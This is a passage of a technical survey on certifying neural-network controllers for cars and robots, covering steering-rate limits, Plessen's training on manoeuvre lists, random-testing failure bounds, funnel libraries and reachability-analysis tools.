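Liao and colleagues compared these options on simulated walking robots with limits on joint speed. Tanh scaling scored higher than clipping in six of eight comparisons, though two of those were nearly ties. Clipping that the learning method did not take into account scored lowest of the three options in seven. A function that flattens more slowly than tanh, z/√(1 + z²), scored highest in all eight, and the same proof applies to it. Plessen's training uses no gradients, so a flat tanh cannot stall it in the same way. But two networks with identical clipped commands get the same score, so the search has no basis for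 choosing between them.

It is less clear whether engineers should train with the limits in place or add them later. With 10,000 training examples, Findeisen and colleagues' drone reached its goal in 102 of 108 flights when they trained it with the layer, and in 60 when they added the layer afterwards. With the full dataset of about 83,000 examples, adding it afterwards did slightly better, with 102 successful flights against 96. In one flight with a layer added later, the drone stopped in mid-air because the corrected command was zero at every step. Training with the limits in place is safer for certification, because adding them later changes the closed loop and engineers would have to repeat every earlier check. Plessen trains this way by treating the limits as part of the vehicle model.

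Later proofs must include the output layer as well as the network. Clipping is the easiest to include because it is piecewise linear, and many verification tools already handle such functions exactly. Scaling is also simple when the steering is away from its end stops, because the new command is then u_prev + 0.3°·a. Near a stop, the width of the allowed interval depends on the previous command, and multiplying that width by the uncertain network output loosens the computed bounds. Each iteration of an iterative projection adds another layer to the proof. When steering and speed have separate limits, scaling followed by a final clip is probably the best choice, and projection is worth the added complexity only for joint limits such as tyre grip.

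### The previous command as part of the state

Suppose two cars have the same position, heading and speed, but one last received a steering command of −20° and the other 0°. In the next step, the first car can steer to −19.7° at most, while the second can steer anywhere from −0.3° to 0.3°. Position, heading and speed therefore do not determine which motions are possible, so every later proof has to include the previous command in the state. Liao and colleagues prove that this expanded state and the new command are enough to determine what can happen next.

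At 30° per second, the first car needs 0.67 s to straighten its wheels. At 120 km/h, it travels about 22 m in that time. With the 20° per second limit in Plessen's 2018 paper, straightening the wheels takes 1 s, and the car travels 33 m. The kinematic model predicts that the car turns by 84° while the wheels straighten at 30° per second, but the model is far outside its valid range here. The 62 m overshoot in Plessen's tests began at this speed and steering angle.

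The kinematic model now has five state variables instead of three, so a grid with ten values per variable has a hundred times as many points. The starting states must also include the previous command. The parking claim in the first section specified the car's position, heading and speed but not its steering angle. A car parked with its wheels turned 40° needs 1.3 s to straighten them, so the claim should also specify that the wheels start straight.

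The network also needs the previous command as an input, because the same network output produces different commands depending on the previous one. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give their controllers both the previous command and the limits of the permitted range.

### The command sent and the motion achieved

The certificate covers the commands that leave the controller. Keeping them within the limits helps the actuator follow them, since, as Liao and colleagues note, hardware may silently discard a command that changes too fast or switch off to protect itself. But the wheels can still lag behind the commanded angle, by up to 3° if the command changes at 30° per second and the response is delayed by 0.1 s. A worn motor may also be slower than its data sheet specifies, and a car climbing a hill may not reach the commanded speed.

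The certificate also doesn't cover tyre grip, so a car can spin while every command stays within its limits. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (Lee and Kong, 2025) studies oversteer caused by the rear tyres losing grip, which the driver or controller has to correct by steering against the skid. Swinging the wheels from 10° on one side to 10° on the other takes 0.67 s. A friction circle helps only if its μ is no higher than the grip of the actual road. Outside forces matter too. When Findeisen and colleagues simulated gusts of wind, the drone sometimes left its safe region although every command was permitted.

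The certificate also does not establish that the controller can steer or brake hard enough to stay on the road. For example, a controller that always holds the wheels at 40° satisfies it. In Plessen's 2018 network for the dynamic model, the formula for the torque command allows at most 2,850 Nm of braking, although the brakes can deliver 4,000 Nm. Every command is within the limits, but the controller can never use the last 29 per cent of the braking torque.

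## Training on a list of manoeuvres and certifying the list

A controller that respects every limit may still never reach its goal. Plessen uses a method called task separation with hill climbing to find, by trial and error, network weights that let the controller reach its goal in a fixed list of manoeuvres. Training simulates every manoeuvre on the list, so it ends with a record of the ones the network completes. Plessen proposes this record, together with the vehicle model, as the certificate.

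### The search

Each training task pairs a start state with a goal state. The engineer writes the list of tasks, sets a time limit and runs this loop:

1. Give the network small random weights.
2. Make many copies of it and add a different random number to every weight in every copy.
3. Simulate every copy on every task until the car reaches the goal, crashes or runs out of time.
4. Keep the copy with the best score and return to step 2.

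The search restarts from new random weights after a set number of rounds and finally returns the best network from all restarts. It has to store that network separately, because step 4 moves on to the best new copy even when the previous network was better.

Until a copy solves every task on the list, it loses one point for each simulated step, so each unsolved task loses it as many points as there are steps in the time limit. A copy that solves fewer tasks quickly can therefore score higher than one that solves more tasks slowly. With three tasks and a limit of 500 steps each, a copy that solves one task in 50 steps loses 1,050 points, while a copy that solves two tasks in 450 steps each loses 1,400. Among copies that solve every task, the one with the shortest total path scores highest.

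The search uses no gradients, so the vehicle model can contain jumps and if-else rules, such as the reset near standstill in the 16-state model. Unlike many gradient methods, it also doesn't need a second network to estimate future rewards.

Plessen used a pole hinged to a moving cart to test whether every copy has to be tried on every task. The tasks were to keep the pole upright and to swing it up from hanging. When every round included both tasks, two of three restarts succeeded, and the whole search took 264 s. When each round used one task drawn at random, the search found no network that could do both.

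Another experiment compared Plessen's search with two standard gradient methods, PPO and DDPG, on a single task: driving to a spot 20 m ahead and stopping there at an angle of 45°. Each method had 1,000 simulated runs. Plessen's search solved the task in 2.1 s, and the other two did not solve it. This is weak evidence about the methods in general, because 1,000 runs is very few for a gradient method, and a reward given only at the goal provides no learning signal until a run succeeds by chance.

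### Tolerances, reward and speed limits

A task counts as solved at the first step where the distance, heading and speed errors are all within their tolerances. Smaller tolerances leave the car closer to the goal but make training longer.

The reward is sparse, meaning that the car gets no credit for getting closer to the goal. Plessen explains this choice with a car that is already on the goal spot but has to turn by 90°. Suppose the penalty at each step were the distance from the spot in metres plus the heading error in radians. Standing still would give a penalty of 1.57 per step. To turn, the car has to drive away from the spot and come back. If that takes 80 per cent of the allowed time at an average distance of 2 m, the total penalty is higher than for never moving, so the search would favour controllers that leave the car parked. Plessen also tried starting with easier tasks, such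 as looser tolerances or smaller turns, and saw no consistent improvement.

The sparse reward was not enough when the goal included a speed. Plessen therefore adds temporary speed limits, called virtual velocity constraints. In one version, the permitted speed range shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance. If the limits start 20 m from a parking spot and the top speed is 50 km/h, the limit at 10 m is 25 km/h. In the other version, the network can only command speeds within 5 km/h of the goal speed throughout the manoeuvre.

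With these limits on, networks with six features solved all 125 straight-line tasks from Plessen's 2018 paper, described earlier. Without them, the best six-feature network solved 88 tasks on the kinematic model and 79 on the dynamic model.

The certificate covers the controller together with its speed limits. If engineers use the limits in training but remove them on the road, the car will drive differently from the simulated runs, and the record of those runs no longer applies.

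### 181 turns with 66 parameters

Plessen's main experiment used the parking turns from the first section, one for every whole degree from 0° to 180°, with tolerances of 0.25 m, 1° and 5 km/h. The smallest network that solved the whole list with ten restarts of 20 rounds each had five inputs, eight hidden units and two outputs. Training it took 31.1 minutes on one graphics processor.

The list is slightly easier than it looks. The 0° task is solved before the car moves, and the speed tolerance tests very little because the temporary limits already keep the commanded speed within 5 km/h of standstill. However, the low speed helps the certificate, because even with the wheels turned 40°, the lateral acceleration is below 0.5 m/s², far inside the range where the kinematic model holds.

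Putting many tasks into one network makes the individual manoeuvres worse. For the 180° turn, the shared network drives back and forth many times around the spot, while an identical network that Plessen trained on that turn alone needed only three moves (forward, reverse, forward). Training that network took 10.6 s, including ten restarts. At that rate, training 181 separate networks would take about 32 minutes, so sharing one network saved no training time, though it did save memory by using 66 parameters instead of 11,946.

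The certificate would not show this difference, because both networks solve the 180° task. An engineer who cares about the number of direction changes or the space the car uses has to include it in the stated property. Checking it requires no extra simulation, because the simulated run already contains the information.

### 14,625 tasks with 10 parameters

The largest experiment in the 2018 paper used the 16-state dynamic model and a network with one hidden unit and ten parameters. The car had to move sideways by up to 3.5 m, about one lane, while keeping its speed or changing it by 10 km/h. The list has 14,625 tasks, one for each combination of 15 sideways distances, 13 starting speeds from 0 to 120 km/h, three speed changes, five previous steering commands and five previous torque commands.

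One network solved 13,685 of the listed tasks, or 94 per cent. Plessen then split the list by starting speed and trained a separate ten-parameter network on each group of 1,125 tasks. Ten of the 13 networks solved their whole group. The networks for 80, 100 and 110 km/h did not, and the 110 km/h network solved only 595 tasks. Plessen retrained these three with twice as many rounds and a time limit of 20 s instead of 15 s, after which they solved all their tasks.

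| Training | Tasks solved | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| One network for the whole list | 13,685 | 22.1 hours |
| 13 networks, one for each starting speed | 13,894 | 8.1 hours |
| The same, with three networks retrained | 14,625 | 12.7 hours |

Splitting the list saved time mainly because the engineer could see which tasks were hard and spend more effort on those. But the certificates for the three retrained networks have a longer time limit than the others, and whether a list counts as solved can depend on that limit. On a shorter list of 585 similar tasks, the best of twelve network sizes solved 554 within 5 s. With 10 s, even the smallest network solved all 585.

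The split also requires the same network to stay in control for the whole manoeuvre, because Plessen assigns each network by starting speed. If a car starts at 50 km/h and the software switches to the 60 km/h network as the car speeds up, the resulting drive is not one of the simulated runs.

"Solved" is a weak property on this list because it only requires the car to reach the goal and does not limit where it goes on the way. Training contains no obstacles either. The run with the 62.1 m overshoot counts as solved, although the car strays nearly 18 lane widths to the side. That run starts at 120 km/h with the wheels turned 20° away from the goal. Plessen included such starts to show that the network can learn hard manoeuvres, and suggests taking future tasks from recorded driving.

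The car's final heading does not count in this experiment. A car that crosses the goal line at 120 km/h and an angle of 10° passes, even though it is within 0.25 m of the line for less than a tenth of a second. For a useful lane-change certificate, the engineer would have to require that the car also points along the road and stays within a stated distance of the goal line. Some of the 14,625 runs would then become counterexamples, and the engineer would have to shorten the list or train the network further.

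### What a checked list proves

The certificate is sound for the listed starts and goals because every run is repeatable. Anyone with the weights, the model code and the list can check it. With a time limit of 30 s, the 181 turns take at most 543,000 simulated steps, which require about 30 million multiplications in the network. An ordinary computer can do this in seconds, whereas training took half an hour.

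The check should use the code that will run in the car. A different processor may round differently, and a different approximation of tanh changes the commands slightly. Over thousands of steps, these differences can change whether a run stays within tolerance.

A run that works at the origin also works at any other position, because the kinematic equations are the same everywhere on a flat surface and the network only receives differences between the car's state and the goal. It also works in any direction, provided the filter measures those differences along the car's starting heading rather than along fixed map axes. Plessen also extends the 181 turns to goals from 181° to 360° by mirroring the steering.

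The certificate does not cover starts or goals between the listed ones. Plessen expects the network to interpolate between them, but this is less certain than the network's small size suggests. The search gives the network unusually large weights, because the random numbers it adds have a standard deviation between 10 and 1,000. If the heading error is divided by 90° before it enters the network, as in the 2018 paper, then with a weight of 100, a change of 1° is enough to move a hidden unit's output from 0 to 0.80, when its maximum is 1. Such a unit works almost like a switch, and its output may jump somewhere between 45° and 46°. Testing 45.5° would show whether the controller works at that heading, but not whether it works at others nearby, such as 45.25°.

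For goals, a lookup method described by Plessen avoids this problem. For every task, the engineer stores the pose the car actually reached and the goal that led to it. On the road, the software picks the stored pose nearest to the desired one and gives the network the matching goal. Plessen intends this for cases where training with tight tolerances takes too long, and otherwise prefers interpolation. For certification the lookup is better, because the network then only receives goals from the list. Even rounding a request for 45.5° to 45° or 46° would bring the car to within 1.5° of the requested heading, so the 181 runs can cover every heading if the user accepts an extra half degree of error.

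Rounding cannot correct for an unlisted start, because the software can choose the goal but not the state the car is in. If the wheels are turned 3° at the start, or the car is still rolling slowly, its run is not on the list. A denser list would cover more starts but still leave gaps between them. Five values for each of four start variables, combined with 181 goals, give 113,125 runs. A computer could simulate these in minutes, but covering all the states between them takes a proof over whole sets of starts. Plessen leaves both unseen starts and differences between the model and the car to future work.

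### Controllers that draw commands at random

Stochastic policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, train controllers that draw each command at random. Plessen objected that certifying these controllers with the average command adds an approximation. It does, because training improved the scores of the random controller, and the average command may perform worse. But this doesn't matter for the certificate, because the engineer runs the listed manoeuvres with the controller that will drive the car, and the results will show any harm from the approximation.

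Plessen's method has the practical advantage of ranking networks by the same runs that later make up the certificate, so when the search finishes, the network has already passed the check. After training with PPO, the engineer has to run the list separately and may find that the network fails some tasks.

Repeating each task many times also lets a tester bound the probability that the random controller itself fails.

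### What random tests add

Suppose the network fails on a fraction p of all starts. The chance that N starts drawn at random all succeed is (1 − p)^N, which is at most e^(−pN). If p were larger than ln(1/β)/N, this chance would be smaller than β. After N runs without a failure, an engineer can therefore state with confidence 1 − β that

p ≤ ln(1/β)/N

For 95 per cent confidence, β is 0.05 and ln(1/β) is about 3, so if 1,000 runs produce no failures, we can conclude at that confidence that the network fails on at most 0.3 per cent of starts. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, states the same rule as 3/n and gives exact bounds of 13.9 per cent after 20 runs without a failure and 5.8 per cent after 50. One failure in 1,000 runs raises the bound to about 0.47 per cent.

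For the turning network, an engineer could draw 1,000 headings at random between 0° and 180°. If the network succeeds on all of them, the headings on which it fails total at most about 0.54°, with 95 per cent confidence, but the test does not show where they are.

*Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers* (Karg, Alamo and Lucia, 2019) proves a more general bound that also applies to measured quantities. If the largest sideways overshoot in 1,000 random runs is 0.8 m, then with 95 per cent confidence at most 0.3 per cent of all runs overshoot by more than that. The number of runs needed does not depend on the number of state variables, so the 16-state model needs no more runs than the kinematic model, although each one takes longer to simulate.

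The runs have to be independent of the controller, as *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* also requires. If engineers test M finished networks on the same runs and keep the best, Karg and colleagues' theorem replaces ln(1/β) in the bound with ln(M/β). With ten networks, the bound after 1,000 clean runs rises from 0.3 to 0.53 per cent. This correction assumes that the networks were fixed before anyone drew the runs. In Plessen's search, each round builds on the results of the previous one, so the test needs new starts drawn after training ends.

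Plessen's grid does not meet these conditions, because its headings are not a random sample and the search selected the network for passing on exactly those headings. Putting the grid's 181 successes into the formula would give a failure rate of at most 1.7 per cent, but that figure would be meaningless. A network that succeeded at every whole degree and failed everywhere in between would pass the list, yet it would almost certainly fail the first run of a random test. The list can still guarantee that the 90° turn works, which a random test cannot. Both tests take little compute in simulation, so a careful engineer would run both.

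In practice, people often test less formally. *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018) also trained a small path-following network without gradients, then checked it by watching its behaviour on some random paths before moving on. By contrast, *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) tested each of two robot controllers in 500 random simulated scenarios to support a claim of at least 99 per cent success at 95 per cent confidence. If no run fails, 300 runs are enough to support that claim.

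A bound of 0.3 per cent is still fairly weak for a car. Someone who parks four times a day makes 1,460 manoeuvres a year, and about four of them could fail. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million runs without a failure, which is realistic in simulation with a network this small but not on a test track. The bound also depends on the distribution of the starts. If bad starts are ten times as common for drivers as they were in the test, the failure rate is ten times as high.

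*Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers* (2022) points out that random testing may find no rare failures even after as many runs as the training used. It describes a faster search, in which a second network learns to predict which starts are likely to lead to failure and the tester concentrates on those. This is a good way to find counterexamples, but the formula above does not apply to the results, because the tester no longer draws the starts from the stated distribution.

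### Linking manoeuvres with funnels

A drive consists of many manoeuvres, and Plessen's 2018 paper suggests linking goals into longer plans. A list of checked runs does not allow this, because a certified turn can end with the car rolling at almost 5 km/h and the wheels at any angle, whereas the next turn on the list starts at rest. This mismatch in speed and steering angle matters because both affect how the car moves next. The starting position and heading can differ, since the software can measure them from wherever the car is.

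The car could stop and straighten its wheels after every turn. Under its hardest braking, Plessen's 2018 car travels another 13 cm before stopping from 5 km/h. With the wheels at 40° and axles 3.5 m apart, it turns a further 1.8° in that distance, so the claimed accuracy would have to be loosened from 1° to 2.8°.

Manoeuvre libraries solve the problem more generally by certifying a set of starting states for each manoeuvre. In *Robust Hybrid Control for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, Frazzoli, Dahleh and Feron (2000) build a library from steady motions, such as driving straight or in a circle, and short manoeuvres that connect them. A feedback controller keeps the vehicle close to each planned motion despite bounded disturbances. Each manoeuvre has a start set C and an end set D, and a vehicle that starts anywhere in C will finish in D. Each steady motion has a set R from which the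 vehicle can recover, and a smaller set Ω in which it then stays.

The vehicle can link manoeuvres in any order the library allows if three conditions hold for every steady motion:

- Ω lies inside the start set C of every manoeuvre that leaves this motion.
- The end set D of every manoeuvre that arrives at this motion lies inside R.
- The same end sets D also lie inside the start set C of every manoeuvre that leaves.

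If the end sets are too large to meet the last condition, Frazzoli and colleagues extend the arriving manoeuvre with a recovery phase, in which the vehicle holds the steady motion until its error is small enough. Stopping and straightening the wheels is a simple recovery phase, with standstill as the steady motion.

Majumdar and Tedrake (2016), in *Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning*, certify the whole course of each manoeuvre as well as its two ends. A funnel F assigns a set of states F(t) to every moment t of the manoeuvre, such that a vehicle that starts in F(0) is in F(t) at every later moment. They describe the funnel by a function V of the time and of the deviation x from the planned path, and a limit ρ that can change over time:

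F(t) = all deviations x with V(t, x) ≤ ρ(t)

To prove that no trajectory leaves the funnel, it is enough to show that V grows more slowly than ρ at the boundary, where V equals ρ, for every permitted disturbance. A vehicle at the edge then moves back inside. A second manoeuvre may follow the first if the end of the first funnel, F₁(T₁), lies inside the start of the second, F₂(0), where T₁ is the time at which the first manoeuvre ends. Since the equations do not depend on the vehicle's position, the planner can shift the second funnel to that position, and only the remaining variables, such as speed, have to fit.

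In these terms, the inlet of each manoeuvre on Plessen's list is a single point. The outlet would have to be exactly the same point.

Majumdar and Tedrake computed 20 funnels for a simple ground vehicle whose speed could vary between 9 and 11 m/s. Any manoeuvre could follow any other. They simulated the vehicle in 100 random fields of obstacles and compared planning with the funnels to a planner that used the same 20 paths and chose the one furthest from the obstacles. The vehicle got much further with the funnels. In one example, the path with the most clearance was a sharp swerve around two obstacles, but the variation in speed could make the vehicle hit one of them. The straight path between the obstacles left less room but was safe, because the vehicle deviates less when it drives straight.

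This takes more computing than a list. Each funnel took five to ten minutes, so 20 took roughly two to three hours, while Plessen's search found and checked 181 turns in half an hour. The funnels are also not quite proven, because Majumdar and Tedrake saved time by replacing the vehicle's equations with polynomial approximations and checking the boundary at only 15 moments in each manoeuvre. They acknowledge that checking sample moments does not give an exact certificate.

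They also tested funnels on a small model aeroplane. In 30 flights of a single manoeuvre, the aeroplane stayed inside its funnel every time. If the flights were independent, the failure rate is below 9.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. With a library of 40 manoeuvres, the aeroplane then cleared 14 of 15 obstacle courses and clipped a pole on the other. On that course the planner had picked an aggressive manoeuvre that pushed the control surfaces to their limits, which the funnel computation had left out. Plessen's training includes the actuator limits in every run, so a checked list does not omit them.

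Large funnels can make a planner too cautious, because they cover every start in the inlet even when the vehicle's state is known more precisely. *Utilizing Dependencies to Obtain Subsets of Reachable Sets* (2019) reduces this problem for a library of car manoeuvres. For a left turn at about 20 m/s, the method takes the stored reachable set for all starts and extracts the much smaller part reachable from the measured state, which is faster than computing a new set. *PiP-X* (2022) stores which funnels can follow which, so a robot can change its plan while moving.

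All these libraries use a separate feedback law for each manoeuvre, usually a simple formula. Plessen's network replaces them with one function for the whole list. This saves memory but makes the sets harder to compute, because every bound has to pass through the network's tanh units at each of several thousand steps.

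## Covering every starting state by reachability analysis

Checking individual runs leaves the starts and goals between them unchecked. Reachability analysis covers these cases by following a whole box of starting states at once. At each step, it computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the closed-loop system can be in. This set is usually larger than the true reachable set, and most of the effort goes into keeping the excess small.

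### The procedure

The engineer picks a box of starting states, for example every position within 5 cm of the origin and every heading within 1° of straight ahead. A range of goals works in the same way, because Plessen's network receives only the differences between the car and its goal. The tool then repeats four steps:

1. Bound the network's output over the current set. This gives a range of commands that contains every command the network can send from there.
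2. Push the set through the vehicle model for one control period, with the command held constant and every permitted disturbance included.
3. Compare the result with the goal and the obstacles.
4. Take the set at the end of the period as the new starting set.

A proof that the car avoids an obstacle requires every reachable set to miss the obstacle, including the sets for times between commands. A proof that the car reaches a goal requires one set to lie entirely inside the goal, because if the set only overlaps the goal, the car may miss it from some starting states.

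The first step must include the output layer that enforces the steering limits, and the state must include the previous command, as explained earlier.

Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) point out in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* that computing the exact output set is NP-hard for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive inputs on and replace negative ones with zero. In the worst case, every known exact method takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Computing a somewhat larger set takes much less computation, so all the tools below do that.

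### One step by hand

Take a car with a wheelbase of 2.69 m, driving at 10 m/s, with a new command every 0.1 s. For small steering angles tan δ is almost equal to δ, so the kinematic model gives the next heading as

ψ_next = ψ + 0.1 · (10/2.69) · δ = ψ + 0.372 δ

Let the controller be δ = −0.5ψ, which steers right whenever the car points left. The initial heading error can be anywhere within ±0.02 rad (about 1.1°).

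With plain intervals, the steering angle lies within ±0.01 rad and the next heading within ±(0.02 + 0.372 · 0.01) = ±0.0237 rad, so the bound on the heading error grows by 19 per cent. But substituting the controller into the equation gives ψ_next = 0.814ψ, so the error actually shrinks by 19 per cent and its true range is ±0.0163 rad.

The excess arises because an interval records the range of one quantity but not how that quantity depends on the others. The bound of 0.0237 combines the heading furthest to the left with the steering angle furthest to the left, and this controller never produces that pair.

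The error then compounds, because each step starts from the set that the previous step produced. Splitting the starting interval into pieces and following each piece separately helps for a while. The table gives the bound on the heading error in either direction, in radians.

| Method | After 0.1 s | After 1 s | After 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | 0.0237 | 0.110 | 0.605 |
| Intervals, 8 pieces | 0.0172 | 0.016 | 0.076 |
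| Intervals, 64 pieces | 0.0164 | 0.0042 | 0.0098 |
| True range | 0.0163 | 0.0026 | 0.0003 |

After two seconds, plain intervals allow a heading error of 35° for a car that is driving almost straight. Adding up the sideways movement gives a bound of 3.1 m, nearly a full lane, when the true figure is 11 cm. This bound is too loose to support any useful claim about staying in a lane, even though the controller is fine.

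Splitting works because a narrow piece can include only a small range of impossible pairs. However, the width of each piece still grows by 19 per cent per step, so splitting only delays the point at which the pieces become too wide. It also requires much more computation when there are more state variables. Cutting each of three variables into 64 pieces gives 262,144 boxes.

### Keeping track of the dependence

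The better remedy is to store how the quantities depend on each other. Current tools do this with linear bounds, zonotopes or Taylor models, and most combine two of these.

Linear bounds enclose the network between two linear functions of its input. The best-known method is CROWN, and the verifier described by Li and colleagues builds on it. CROWN first encloses each unit between two straight lines. If the input to a ReLU unit ranges from −1 to 3, the upper line runs from 0 at the left end to 3 at the right end, so it is 0.75 too high at an input of zero. CROWN then works backwards from the last layer to the first and combines these lines into bounds on the whole network. In the example above, the controller is itself a straight line, so both bounds equal −0.5ψ, and substituting them gives the true range of ±0.0163.

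Splitting tightens the bounds here too. If the pieces meet where the unit's input is zero, the ReLU is a straight line on each piece and the bounds become exact. The bounds for tanh never become exact, but they tighten quickly as the pieces get narrower. The verifier by Li and colleagues automatically splits any box whose bound is too loose to prove the property, then tries again, processing tens of thousands of pieces at a time on a graphics processor.

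A zonotope is a set described by a centre and a list of directions. Each direction is multiplied by its own number β between −1 and 1, and every choice of these numbers gives one point of the set. In the example, the heading is 0.02β and the steering angle is −0.01β, with the same β. The next heading is therefore 0.02β − 0.0037β = 0.0163β, which again gives the true range. Zonotopes pass through the linear parts of a network without loss. Each ReLU or tanh unit can add one more direction to cover its nonlinearity, so the list gets long. The tool occasionally has to shorten it, which loses some of the dependence between variables.

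*Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026) defines a Taylor model as a polynomial plus an error interval that always contains the difference between the true function and the polynomial. In reachability analysis the polynomial is usually a function of the starting state, so it tracks how later states depend on the starting state over many steps. Taylor models suit the vehicle equations, which contain curved functions such as cos ψ and tan δ. For steering angles up to 0.01 rad, tan δ equals δ with an error of at most 0.0000004, so a full proof of the example only has to add that small interval. At 40° this approximation would be off by 0.14, so the polynomial would need more terms.

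Taylor models can also include time as a variable, so that they cover the car's motion between commands. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) describes the usual way to find the error interval. The tool starts with a trial interval and puts the polynomial with this error through the equations of motion once more. If the resulting error lies inside the trial interval, that interval is a valid bound. Otherwise the tool enlarges it and repeats the check.

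A Taylor model can still lose the dependence inside its error interval. If a real network stays within 0.0005 rad of the line −0.5ψ, each step adds just under 0.0002 rad of heading error. A zonotope gives each error its own direction, and the controller shrinks them all in later steps, so their total stays below 0.001 rad. If a Taylor model adds them up as intervals, the errors already accumulated grow by 19 per cent at each step, and the total reaches 0.0045 rad after one second, which is more than the whole true range without these errors.

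The usual fix is shrink wrapping, which moves the accumulated error back into the polynomial part. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), early tools for closed loops often produced very loose reachable sets, and later versions of one of them, Verisig, added shrink wrapping to tighten them.

Reachability analysis can also cover controllers that optimise while driving, as well as trained networks. Le and colleagues do this by treating every step of the optimiser as part of the system. For a pole balanced on a cart, the formula for one entry of the gradient is a fraction with 31,158 terms in the numerator and 486 in the denominator. Propagating a set of states through a small trained network is far easier, which is another argument for training offline.

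### Car-like problems in the 2026 competition

Sasaki and colleagues ran four tools on the same 12 problems, using the same computer. Two of the problems, cruise control and driving to a goal, appeared in the first section. In a third, called navigation, a small robot starts at rest somewhere in a 20 cm square and must drive around an obstacle and be in a one-metre goal square after 6 s. The navigation problem includes two networks of the same size, one trained with standard reinforcement learning and one with set-based training, described below.

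CORA uses a curved kind of zonotope throughout. CROWN-Reach, from the University of Illinois, combines CROWN's linear bounds for the network with Taylor models for the vehicle. JuliaReach combines zonotopes with Taylor models. The fourth tool, immrax, treats the network as reacting continuously. The times below are in seconds.

| | Cruise control | Driving to a goal | Navigation, standard training | Navigation, set-based training |
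|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting positions | Front car within 20 m, own car within 1 m | 5 cm × 5 cm | 20 cm × 20 cm | 20 cm × 20 cm |
| Time covered | 5 s | 10 s | 6 s | 6 s |
| Commands in that time | 50 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| CORA | 3.2 | 8.0 | 411.6 | 2.3 |
| CROWN-Reach | 2.9 | 10.5 | 134.9 | 22.5 |
| JuliaReach | 0.5 | 7.1 | Not proved | 7.6 |
| immrax | 0.1 | No result | No result | 32.6 |

Cruise control is easy for all four tools. The cars drive in a straight line, the front car brakes at only about 2 m/s², and the gap starts at least 26 m larger than the required distance, so even fairly loose reachable sets contain no unsafe gaps.

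Driving to a goal leaves a much smaller margin, since in simulation the vehicle enters the target box only at the very end of the 10 s. JuliaReach had to split the starting box into 21 pieces and compute the reachable set at exactly 10 s, because the set for the whole last time interval was too large to fit in the target box.

CROWN-Reach needed 640 pieces, each about 5 mm by 12.5 mm, for the standard navigation network, but only 25 for the network with set-based training.

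These starting boxes are small compared with what a driver needs. Covering a square metre of starting positions with patches of 5 cm by 5 cm takes 400 boxes. The box in the competition also spans only 0.01 rad of heading, so covering a range of 10° takes 18 times as many. If every box took as long as the one in the competition, CORA would need about 16 hours for all 7,200. This is practical because the boxes are independent, so many computers can share the work. However, allowing for a range of speeds as well would multiply the number of boxes again.

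The vehicle models are also simpler than a car. In the last two problems, the network commands the turning rate directly, so the vehicle can turn on the spot. In the kinematic model, the turning rate is (v/L) tan δ, a product that makes the bounds looser when the speed v and steering angle δ are both uncertain.

All the networks are small. Sasaki and colleagues give an upper limit of about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, with at most 12 inputs and 6 outputs. Plessen's parking network has only eight hidden units.

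The number of commands adds to the difficulty caused by the network's size. At a sampling time of 0.01 s, the 30 s parking claim involves 3,000 commands, and the sets can grow at each one. The closest competition problem, the pole on a cart, has a new command every 0.02 s for 10 s, or 500 commands. Only CORA proved a version of it, after cutting every side of the starting box to 40 per cent of its length, which leaves 2.6 per cent of the original volume. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the problem is hard because the commands are so frequent.

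The large weights from Plessen's training add a second obstacle. They can make a hidden unit work almost like a switch, so that its output can be anywhere between −1 and 1 over even a small box of states. The set of possible commands then soon includes steering hard left and hard right. A proof may well fail for this network even though it has only 66 parameters. An engineer who wants a proof should probably train with smaller weights and a longer sampling time. At 0.1 s, the same manoeuvre takes 300 commands.

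### Held and continuous commands

Because immrax treats commands as continuous, while the other three tools hold them between samples, its verdicts can differ from theirs.

In the single pendulum problem, a network has to swing a pendulum towards the upright position so that, from 0.5 s onwards, its angle is at most 1 rad. The network sends a new command every 0.05 s. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved this property for the case where each command is held until the next one. The property is false if the command changes continuously, and immrax found a starting state in the corner of the box of starting states from which the pendulum is still outside the permitted range at 0.5 s.

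Both results are correct, because they concern different closed loops. Here the loop that the engineer would build is the safe one, but in another case it could easily be the unsafe one. The certificate should therefore state how the tool modelled the command between samples. For the same reason, immrax's fast time on cruise control is not directly comparable with the other tools' times.

### Verified, refuted or unknown

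A reachability tool returns one of three results, and each calls for a different response.

"Verified" means that the property holds for every starting state in the box, on the stated vehicle model and for the stated time. Overestimating the reachable sets does not invalidate this result, because if a set that is too large misses the obstacle, the true set inside it does too.

"Refuted" means that the tool found a counterexample, a starting state from which the property fails. A computed set that touches the obstacle doesn't prove failure, because the part touching it may contain no state the car can reach. Tools therefore look for counterexamples by simulating from one starting state at a time, and JuliaReach and CORA confirm a failing run with sets. In the competition's aeroplane problem, JuliaReach started from the highest value of every variable, and the aeroplane left its permitted region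 within seven control periods.

An engineer can add the starting state from a counterexample to the training tasks or cut it out of the starting box. A counterexample shows that the controller fails from at least one state in the box, but the controller may still work from most of the others.

A result of "unknown" means the tool neither proved nor disproved the property, and it often depends more on the tool than on the controller. For one controller of a double pendulum, CORA returned unknown after 6 s, CROWN-Reach proved the property in 67 s with 225 pieces, and JuliaReach proved it in 14 minutes with 72. For a drone with 12 state variables, JuliaReach could prove the property only after shrinking six sides of the starting box to a hundredth of their length, while CORA proved it for the full box in 33 s.

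For some problems, no tool that has tried has proved or disproved the required property. In a spacecraft docking problem, simulations suggest that the controller works, but the sets of reachable states that CORA computes grow too large within the 40 s analyzed to confirm it. JuliaReach proved the property only for half the original range of starting velocities.

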